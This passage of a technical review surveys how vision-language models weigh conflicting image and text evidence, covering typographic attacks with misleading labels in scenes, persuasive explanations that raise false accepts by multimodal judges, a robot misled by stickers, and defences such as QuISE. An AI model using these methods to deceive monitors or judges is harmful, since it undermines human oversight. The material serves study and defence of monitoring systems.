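*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) turned this observation into a formula. The study used 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. The questions came from DocVQA, VQAv2 and RealworldQA, which covers everyday scenes. The false passages for the DocVQA and VQAv2 questions came from *Words or Vision*. The study tested four small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

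The researchers then blurred the image with a radius of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words in the passage with random ones. Combining the six levels of each gave 36 versions of every question. The models moved gradually toward the text's answer as the image became blurrier, and toward the image's answer as the passage became more garbled.

Call the text's answer *a*_T and the image's answer *a*_V, and let *q* be the question, *t* the passage and *v* the image. The model's preference is the log-odds between the two answers when it has everything:

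*s*_J = log [ P(*a*_T | *t*, *v*, *q*) / P(*a*_V | *t*, *v*, *q*) ].

A positive score favours the text's answer, a negative score favours the image's, and zero is an even split. The proposed rule predicts this score from measurements in which the model never sees the two sources together:

*s*_J = β_T *e*_T + β_V *e*_V + π₀.

The prior π₀ is the same log-odds when the model has only the question, which makes it the language prior from earlier, restricted to two answers. The text evidence *e*_T is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds from π₀, and the visual evidence *e*_V is how far the image alone moves them. Since the image supports the other answer, *e*_V is normally negative. The weights β_T and β_V are how heavily each kind of evidence counts when both are present. They are fixed for a given model and set of questions, while *e*_T and *e*_V vary by example.

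The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. That ratio compares how probable the evidence would be under each answer. Barua and colleagues assume that the model treats text and image as independent once the answer *A* is fixed:

P(*t*, *v* | *A*) = P(*t* | *A*) · P(*v* | *A*).

The likelihood ratio then splits into one factor for the text and one for the image, and their logarithms are added. A calibrated observer would give each logarithm a weight of one. The researchers let the weights vary because studies of human perception had found that people also favor one sense, often vision.

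The assumption describes only how the model combines its sources, which may not actually be independent. An agent's report may repeat a mistake that the agent made in reading the same screenshot. A judge that adds the report to the screenshot as separate evidence would then count the same misreading twice.

As an invented example, let *e*_T = 4, *e*_V = −2, π₀ = 0, β_T = 0.6 and β_V = 1. The score is 0.6 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.4, which the logistic function turns into a 60% chance of the text's answer. The text's answer is more likely even though the image has the larger weight, because the passage supplies twice as much evidence. The same weights give different results when the evidence changes. If blur weakens *e*_V to −0.5, the score rises to 1.9 and the chance to 87%. If the image stays sharp but a vaguer passage halves *e*_T to 2, the score falls to −0.8 and the chance to 31%.

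### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using only the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the model's preferences on new questions in the 25 versions in which both sources were degraded. The table compares the rule with four alternatives by *R*², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
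|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow whichever source gives the more confident answer | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with both weights at one | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights (the proposed rule) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also let each source change the effect of the other | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also fit a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

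The poor result in the first row shows that the models blend the two sources rather than choosing one, so a conflicting picture lowers the probability of the text's answer even when that answer remains the more likely one. In Xu's sketch of video judges, text shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount whatever the frames show. The fourth row suggests that this is a good approximation for these models, since letting the effect of text depend on the image improved the fit by no more than 0.001.

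That result also suggests that false text does little to change how these models read the picture. In case it does, *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) uses a "witness" reading made without the text.

The researchers also tested other kinds of damage, blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages so that they stayed fluent but supported their answer less and less. Weights from the blur experiment predicted the new preferences almost as well as freshly fitted ones, with *R*² at most 0.021 lower.

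Documents were especially sensitive to image quality. Blur with a radius of only two pixels moved Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image's answer to the text's. The researchers had already shrunk the documents from about 4.2 million pixels on average to 0.28 million to match the photographs, which makes fine print especially hard to read. Operators who shrink screenshots to save tokens may weaken the visual evidence in the same way. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern without any blur. Models corrected a false count in the prompt when there were few objects but stopped as the number grew.

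### Why studies disagree about which source wins

The fitted weights suggest a different description of what Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text". Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of visual evidence, while Gemma3-4B gave it 0.96 to 1.27 times the weight and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 1.06 to 1.45 times. But for every model on every set of questions, undamaged passages supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged images. A passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the answer from the image.

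The same model can therefore seem to favour text in one study and images in another. With undamaged inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned slightly toward the image on documents and toward the text on everyday scenes. It weighted visual evidence more heavily in both, but on everyday scenes the weighted text evidence averaged about +2.3 and the weighted visual evidence about −1.2. On documents the two nearly cancelled out.

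For oversight, a false accept does the same harm whether the model accepted because the text evidence was strong or because it weights text heavily, but the remedies differ. A sharper or closer image adds visual evidence, while changing how the model weights text and images probably requires training.

Other disagreements come from what researchers ask models to do. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired images with false captions and asked four models with 7 billion parameters to report either what the image showed or what the caption stated. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision made most of their errors when asked for the caption, reporting the image instead. LLaVA-1.5 followed the caption on some sets of images, and Qwen2.5-VL did so on two sets of tiny pictures but was otherwise balanced. Hua and colleagues present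 this as a challenge to the idea that VLMs always favour text. The results also show that a preference for images can be a fault, for instance in a judge checking the contents of a log.

In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the clearest preference for images. They tested ten models that accept sound as well as text and images, using 1,000 combinations in which all three disagreed. Eight of the ten chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%, while Gemini 3 Flash chose the image in 82%. Without the sound, all ten models favoured the image over the text.

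However, Yan and colleagues asked which option best described what the example was "mainly about", which has no correct answer. The text also made no claim about the picture. For example, the text might say that a bird is squawking while the image shows a vehicle. A model that picks the vehicle has not rejected a false description of the image, so these figures do not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro would reject a false log.

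*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) reports that models favoured text on simple queries and moved toward images as the queries became more complex. Across models and tasks, the share of answers that followed the image minus the share that followed the text ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 percentage points. Under the additive rule, harder queries could weaken the text evidence or change the weights. Barua and colleagues point out that measuring *e*_T and *e*_V at each level of difficulty would show which of these happens.

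An earlier study had already tried to separate a model's ability from its leaning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, controlled how hard it was to find a colour in the image and to infer one from the text. An easy text states that the square is blue, and a harder one states that it has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured the entropy *H* of the model's answer from each source alone, which is high when the model is unsure, and compared the two with

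Δ*H* = 2(*H*_text − *H*_image) ÷ (*H*_text + *H*_image).

In all six models, the chance of following the text fell steadily as Δ*H* rose. A model's balance point is the value of Δ*H* at which it follows each source half the time. A negative balance point means that the model leans toward vision, because the text has to be the easier source for the model to follow it even half the time. The Qwen models had negative balance points, while those of the LLaVA models were near zero or positive.

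Both methods show that relative certainty matters, but they don't always agree on which way a model leans. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL leaned strongly toward vision. Barua and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter version weighted text somewhat more heavily and the 7-billion version weighted the two about equally. The studies used different tasks and measures, so an operator shouldn't treat a leaning from one study as a fixed property of the model. The additive rule could plausibly reconcile the conflicting reports, but nobody has yet tested it on most of the models they covered.

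Measures of attention do not settle the dispute either. *When Language Overrules* sorted questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favoured text. Adding the image raised accuracy by 20 points in the group where attention favoured text most, and lowered it by five points in the group where attention favoured text least.

### Longer arguments and larger models

The cue-combination experiment tested only small, open models, with replications on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Its score compares two answers that the researchers supply, so a model can't respond that the sources conflict or that the image is unreadable. When the researchers let the models reason before choosing between the same two answers, the choice matched the sign of *s*_J in 75–82% of consistent cases. The image alone failed to produce the intended preference in 9–31% of undamaged examples, so some cases in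 which text appeared to override the image were failures to read the image.

The passages were also short and were not written to persuade. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with text written to argue against the image. After one round of persuasion, performance fell by more than 48% on average.

Misleading text can also look like ordinary professional work. *MC-CXR* (2026) placed misleading preliminary notes beside chest X-rays. On average across models, the notes changed 78.1% of the decisions that had been correct from the X-ray alone. The benchmark also tested other misleading text and misleading visual context. When text changed an answer, the model switched to the answer the text suggested in 74.6% of cases, compared with 17.6% for visual context. Misleading text therefore pushes models toward a particular error, which is more useful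 than general confusion to someone who wants a specific verdict.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest of these experiments to oversight. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged proposed answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. For each combination of image, question and proposed answer, only the accompanying explanation changed. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations, which supported the proposed answer whether it was right or wrong.

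| Average of 14 judges | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive explanation | 70.1% | 12.6% |

This is roughly what an additive rule predicts, since an explanation that always argues for approval makes judges more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the drop in false rejects almost made up for the extra false accepts. Cai and colleagues found that judges became more willing to accept answers, with no clear average change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

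Rhetoric made the explanations no more misleading on average. The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques, and the persuasiveness of their language did not correlate with how much they misled the judges. Filler with no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges were swayed by text that specifically supported the answer they were judging, which an honest but mistaken agent also writes whenever it explains its work.

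The false-accept rates are high partly because the questions were hard. The judges could answer only 52% of them. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

Two closed models went against the trend. With a plain explanation, false accepts fell from 38.5% to 32.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 71.9% to 61.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. GPT-5.4 followed the majority, and its false accepts rose from 64.6% to 72.9%. Recent closed models are therefore not always resistant to misleading explanations, so developers have to test the particular judge they plan to use.

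On that second set, the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer, even when the answer was wrong. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with both the explanation and the box. The box contained no words and made the object easier to find, but the judges approved more wrong answers when it was added.

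## Experiments with misleading words inside the scene

Other experiments put the misleading words in the scene itself. Anyone who can place a note in front of the camera can do this without needing access to the model or its prompt.

The first experiments of this kind used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. CLIP doesn't write answers, so it isn't a VLM in the sense used here, but some VLMs use it as their visual encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that a handwritten label could make CLIP misidentify an object. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a note reading "iPod", and a dog as a pizza because of the word "pizza". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested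 researching such attacks.

### Why a written word can act like the object it names

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Let f(*x*) be the vector for image *x* and g(*c*) the vector for caption *c*, both scaled to length one. Their similarity is

s(*x*, *c*) = f(*x*) · g(*c*).

In training, the model receives a batch of images from the web with their captions. The loss for image *i* is

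−log [ exp(s(*x*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(*x*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)/τ) ],

where the sum covers every caption in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when an image matches its own caption better than it matches the others.

An encoder that recognises written words will match some pictures to their captions more easily, because the caption of a book cover often repeats the title and the caption of a shop front often repeats the name over the door. But the caption "taxi" has the same vector whether the picture shows a taxi or only a sign with that word on it. Training therefore pulls both kinds of picture toward that vector, and the loss has no term that keeps them apart.

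To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user turns each candidate label into a caption, such as "a photo of a clock", and picks the caption most similar to the photograph. If a note reading "taxi" sits beside a clock, the photograph resembles both the clock caption and the taxi caption, and the word may add more similarity than the clock does. CLIP can return "a clock beside a note reading taxi" only if the user includes that caption.

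Goh and colleagues found the same overlap inside CLIP. OpenAI reports that one unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and activating it with dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Later researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads that process text.

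A word in an image shifts CLIP's prediction toward whatever the word names, whether or not that object is there, so correct labels raise its accuracy. In the blog post *Pixels still beat text*, a researcher pasted handwritten labels naming the correct class onto the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

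By 2024, researchers had found that VLMs share CLIP's weakness to misleading text, even though a VLM could report both the clock and the note. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the weakness as widespread among well-known commercial and open models. While testing their explanations for it, the researchers reduced the loss of performance from 42.07% to 13.90%. Earlier attacks had picked the wrong word at random. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) instead had models propose the misleading text, and these attacks lowered classification performance by up to 33%.

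Most experiments pasted the words in digitally, but Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, placed handwritten notes in real scenes. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street, with each object beside a sticky note bearing an unrelated word or phrase. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

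The researchers made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with paint that matched the note's colour. The note stayed in the picture, so a difference in accuracy between the two versions shows the effect of the writing rather than of an extra object. In a third version, they put the word back in a computer font.

Every model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 models that match images to text, as CLIP does, accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points with the handwritten words and 36 with the digital ones. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the word about twice as often as the object.

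They also asked 12 VLMs which of the two things the image depicted. The table gives accuracy for nine of them.

| VLM | Writing covered | Writing visible | Loss in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
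| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |

The paired photographs are strong evidence that words in the image cause these errors. They do not show how often such words occur in real monitoring, because the researchers put such words in every picture. If one image in 1,000 contained a misleading label and a model's accuracy fell by 15 points on those images, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.015 points. This small average drop is little reassurance when someone is trying to deceive the monitor, because that person chooses which images contain the label and may need only one.

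### What makes a model susceptible

Training data makes a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of the same design, ViT-B-16, trained on different collections of web images. Accuracy with the writing visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. With one collection, accuracy was 88.7% unfiltered but only 71.2% after its makers kept just the images that an OpenAI CLIP model matched well to their captions. The filter may have favoured pictures whose captions repeat the words in them, and so trained the new model to rely on written words as CLIP does.

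Models that divide the image into smaller patches were generally more susceptible, as were all models when the note took up more of the picture. Both results fit the idea that a model has to be able to read a word to be misled by it. In the appendices of *SCAM*, one matching model from the smallest tier of training data scored 74.7% without the writing and 74.3% with it. That model had probably not learned to read, so its stability is no advantage for a monitor that also has to inspect documents.

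In a VLM, the language model can make up for much of the encoder's weakness. All the LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI encoder, which fell to 33.9% accuracy by itself, yet the 34-billion-parameter version kept 84.9%. Larger models don't always do better, though. Llama 3.2 Vision did worse with 90 billion parameters than in its smaller version, and Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion than with 4 billion.

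Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one did not help in an experiment by Westerhoff and colleagues. They trained a small LLaVA model with an encoder that had lost only 25 points in the matching test, compared with 65 for the original encoder. With the writing visible, the new model scored 45.5% and the original LLaVA scored 54.7%. The new model was also less accurate without the writing, and the writing lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount. The experiment used one small language model with no tuning, so a better-integrated encoder might still help.

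Adding an instruction to the prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks hardly changed the results either. Deng and colleagues had also found that telling models to focus on the image did little to stop false descriptions from misleading them.

Larger LLaVA models read text better and are less affected by the notes, which suggests that better reading doesn't necessarily make a VLM easier to mislead. But Kimura and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with better OCR were more susceptible to instructions placed in images. The two findings may concern different abilities, the first recognising that a label is irrelevant and the second refusing a command.

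### Better-chosen words and newer models

An unrelated word on a sticky note is a fairly weak attack, because "taxi" is an implausible answer to a question about a clock. SceneTAP (Cao et al., 2025) uses a language model to plan the misleading text and its position together, so that the text looks natural in the scene. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four VLMs on SceneTAP, the SCAM photographs and a set of self-generated attacks. The table gives the models' accuracy with the misleading words present.

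| VLM | SCAM photographs | SceneTAP | Self-generated attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

Plain handwritten notes mislead newer models less. GPT-4o mini scored 84.7% on these photographs and GPT-4.1 mini scored 99.1%, although the two studies may have worded their questions differently. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have also improved a great deal since the early LLaVA versions.

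Well-chosen misleading words still cause many errors. Some errors in the last column may come from the questions themselves, but when Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading words, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 76.7%, so the words account for at least 21.9 points of its errors. Researchers do not appear to have published comparable tests of the leading models of late 2026. Good results on SCAM would not show that those models resist well-chosen words, since a small model from 2025 already gets a nearly perfect score on it.

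### A robot that fetches the label

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) report in *Not What You Asked For* that SceneTAP also misled VLMs when its creators placed the words in real surroundings. Their own experiment tested how a misleading label affected a robot's actions. In a simulated home, the robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's likely route, closer to its starting point than the object itself.

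The robot's software crops each object its detector finds, and CLIP scores the crop against the name of the goal. Without stickers, other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the real goal between 0.28 and 0.30, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.28. A sticker with the right word could score in the same range as the goal. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a higher one would also reject the real object.

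The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes, or 68%. In 37 of them it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife standing in front of the sticker. The sticker had no effect in the remaining 19 episodes, where the viewing angle or an obstruction kept its score below the threshold.

The error also persisted after the sticker was out of view. The robot stored the label in a map of the home, sometimes wandered elsewhere for several seconds, and then returned to pick up the sticker without checking again. A monitor that writes a description of each frame and later reasons from its notes could likewise keep relying on a misread label.

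However, the 68% comes from a system that Iranmanesh and Liu modified for the test. The standard robot software identifies objects with a detector that does not respond to written labels, so they added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. They first confirmed the weakness in EmbCLIP, a navigation agent built by another team. They kept only 59 of 1,199 episodes, because in the rest the robot failed before reaching the final placement even without a sticker. The rate therefore shows what a label can do to a robot that would otherwise reach that step, not how often household robots would fail. Tests that show misleading signs to safety guards are closer to monitoring.

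### When models and people read different words

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, studied how the appearance of text changes its influence. They measured how often models complied with harmful requests rendered as images, not how often they made mistakes about objects, so the exact rates don't carry over to labels. In GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, compliance was lowest for very small text, rose as the text became readable and then levelled off. Heavy blur reduced compliance in all four models. Rotating the image cut it by roughly half in every model except GPT-4o.

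The researchers also used two separate embedding models to turn each picture of a request and its plain-text version into vectors. Across font sizes, the attack succeeded more often when the two vectors were closer, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93. The CLIP explanation would predict this, but distance and success may both simply depend on how legible the text is.

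Poor image quality does not usefully protect a monitor from misleading words in a scene, because blur obscures the rest of the scene as well as the words. Barua and colleagues also found that models relied more on the accompanying text when the image was blurred.

Models cannot always read text that people can. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contain two phrases in the same place, one drawn in thin outlines and the other formed by soft shading. Ten people read the outlined phrase in 99.7% of the images and the shaded one in 96.3%. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

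When asked only to transcribe the text, these models read the outlined phrase in 80.3% to 98.7% of images and never fully read the shaded one. When the instructions explained the two layers and how to separate them, the models fully read the shaded phrase in at most 1% of images. With those instructions, the Gemini models reported two phrases for most images, but the second was usually incomplete or invented.

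The models could recognise the shaded letters. When the researchers shrank the images until the thin lines disappeared, the models read the shaded phrase in 93.7% to 100% of cases. The sharp outlines had evidently kept them from using the shading, much as a label can keep a model from using an object's appearance.

None of these phrases was a false label, so the study doesn't test whether false text misleads recent models. It does show that a human reviewer and a model can report different words from the same image. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks might cause similar problems, but they tested only one style of lettering and no real documents.

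### Replacing the misleading words

Lu and colleagues designed QuISE as a defence that needs no access to a model's internals. They first tested whether misleading words lower accuracy through their appearance or their meaning. On 600 images, two open VLMs averaged 88.9% accuracy without the words and 57.1% with them. Changing only the words' appearance, such as their font or contrast, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Removing the words or changing their meaning, for example by substituting random letters, raised it to 86.6%, recovering over nine tenths of the lost accuracy, so visual clutter can explain little of the effect.

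A second experiment replaced the misleading words with other real words. Words relevant to the question still influenced the answer, and accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with false words than with true ones. Words unrelated to the question had little influence, whether or not they fitted the scene. The dangerous text for a monitor is therefore text that offers an answer to the question the monitor is checking.

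QuISE uses this result in several steps. The VLM reads the text in the image, and OCR software locates it. The VLM then selects the pieces of text that might affect its answer. Editing software replaces them with words unrelated to both the question and the scene, and repeats this with a different set of words to make a second edited image. If *y*₀ is the answer to the original image and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers to the edited ones, the final answer is

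*y* = *y*₁ if *y*₁ and *y*₂ are valid and agree; otherwise *y* = *y*₀.

The second edit protects questions that depend on the text. If someone asks about the words on a sign, two different replacements should produce two different answers. When they do, QuISE returns to the original image.

On 8,558 attacked images, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. Across the four VLMs, it corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the words had caused and introduced errors in only 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite them. A rival method, which prompts the model to inspect suspicious text before answering, slightly lowered GPT-4.1 mini's overall accuracy.

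QuISE lowers scores when the text is genuine and the question depends on it. On two sets of such questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only about 80% of its usual score with QuISE, and about 40% with a single edit and no agreement check. The agreement check helps a great deal but can't catch every case, since a model may give the same wrong answer to both edited images.

QuISE changed none of the 9,006 answers from right to wrong on three sets of photographs that didn't require reading text. It is therefore much better suited to a camera that checks whether a crate is empty than to a system that judges screenshots, which often has to check text such as a confirmation message or order total.

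## Studies of what happens inside the model

When a VLM calls a green banana yellow, the answer does not show whether the model failed to detect the green or detected it but did not use it. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and not from the leading closed models.

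### Probes and interventions

At each layer of its network, a VLM holds a vector for every image patch and every word. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from these vectors. If *h* is a vector from one layer, a linear probe for the colour green computes

p(green | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ is the logistic function and training sets *w* and *b* from pictures whose colours are known. If the probe works on new pictures, the colour is readable at that layer. The model itself may still never use it, because the researchers added the probe and the later layers may compute something else.

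In an intervention, researchers test whether the model uses a component by changing that component and checking whether the answer changes. For example, they might set its output to zero or replace its activations with those from another picture.

What a probe shows also depends on what it was trained to detect. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that blurring the part of the image relevant to the question left 40% to 97% of outputs unchanged, even when a probe on the model's vision encoder detected the blur. But an encoder's output can contain enough information to detect blur without containing the detail needed to answer the question.

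### Wrong answers with the right evidence inside

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Linear probes could detect the colour a tenth of the way through the network and identify it almost perfectly by the middle. The probes' confidence was about the same whether the model went on to answer "yellow" or "blue". The strength of the model's colour encoding was barely better than chance at predicting whether it would answer correctly.

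The researchers conclude that the models detect the colour in the picture but fail to act on it. To test this, they ran each model on a picture of a yellow banana and copied its activations into the run on a blue one. In nine models, this changed 60% to 84% of all answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour, and the image patches accounted for nearly all of the effect. However, copying these activations replaces evidence of a blue banana with evidence of a yellow one, much like swapping the picture. The result confirms that the models use the image when they answer correctly, but it doesn't explain why they sometimes answer "yellow" when the evidence of blue is still there.

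Strengthening the visual signal, a more direct test of the conclusion, raised accuracy in three models by at most 3.8 points (from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2). If these models encode the colour but don't use it, researchers have not yet found an effective way to make them use it.

Small details are harder to read than colours. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used the altered pictures of Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with three legs. On 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 normal pictures and six altered ones. The researchers trained probes to read the count at every layer. When the model wrongly gave the familiar count, the probes could clearly read the correct count at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion version. In the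 remaining cases the probes found no clear trace of the correct count, so poor perception may explain many of those errors.

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the readable count affected the answer. For each pair of pictures *p* and layer *l*, they measured

*u*ₚ,ₗ = change in the probe's preference for the correct count over the familiar one

*M*ₚ = change in the model's own final preference between the same two counts,

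where each change is the value for the altered picture minus the value for the normal one. If the model uses what the probe reads, pairs with a larger *u* should also have a larger *M*. In the 3-billion-parameter model, an increase of one standard deviation in *u* went with an increase in *M* of only 0.12 in layers 12 to 23, but 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model also showed a consistent link only in later layers.

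An intervention on the smallest model gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the normal picture's vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, with the altered picture's vector. This shifted the log-odds toward the correct count by 0.07 when done at the start of layer 27, by 0.23 after that layer's attention step, and by 0.30 at the final layer.

Replacing the vector at the final layer reproduces the model's preference for the altered picture, so 0.30 is the full average effect of adding the leg. This effect multiplies the odds of the correct count by only about 1.35. The low values in earlier layers are harder to interpret, because the image patches still came from the normal picture and later layers could recover the familiar count from them.

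Ordinary benchmarks may not expose this weakness. Across twelve of them, the three models kept 29% to 48% of their answers unchanged through seven levels of increasing blur, the last of which made outlines unrecognisable. On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE object questions, 93.3% of these unchanged answers were correct.

Visual evidence can also override what a model has learned about the world. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters by showing them pictures such as a blue strawberry and asking what colour a strawberry usually is. The models answered only 17.7% to 55.7% of these questions correctly, because they often reported the colour in the picture.

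The researchers then disabled selected attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. Disabling 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads switched 68% to 96% of the correct answers about an object's usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed at most 7.5% of answers about the pictured object itself. These models seem to answer from the picture by default, with a few heads supplying remembered knowledge when the question requires it.

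These results fit the cue-combination model, in which the outcome depends on the strength of the evidence on each side, because the colour of a large object is much stronger visual evidence than one extra leg. The study analysed only objects for which a model had answered both questions correctly. The heads it found may therefore not be what causes a model to give the usual answer to a question about the picture.

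### Attention on the right part of the page

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined where models direct their attention, using images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. Deeper layers gave the marked regions more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

The researchers used this attention to edit the image. On 100 examples, they identified the tenth of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. For a new image, they averaged and smoothed the attention of those layers into a score *e* between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and then set

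new brightness = (0.5 + 0.5*e*) × old brightness.

Pixels that receive the most attention keep their brightness, and pixels that receive none lose half of theirs. The model then answers from the edited image. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about text in photographs, documents, infographics and receipts.

| Model | Original image | Highlighted image | Source of the highlight |
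|---|---:|---:|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4% | 54.1% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% | 78.4% | Itself |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 75.8% | Itself |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6% | 61.2% | Itself |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 75.3% | Itself |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 83.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3% | 82.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

The average gain was 5.67 points. For the LLaVA and InternVL models, extracting attention used too much memory, so the highlight came from another model. Their gains show that a good highlight helps, but not that these models had found the right region themselves.

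The prompt also differed for highlighted images, with an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could raise the score when the correct answer is printed in the image. Another instruction, to focus on the most relevant visual evidence, changed accuracy by less than one point.

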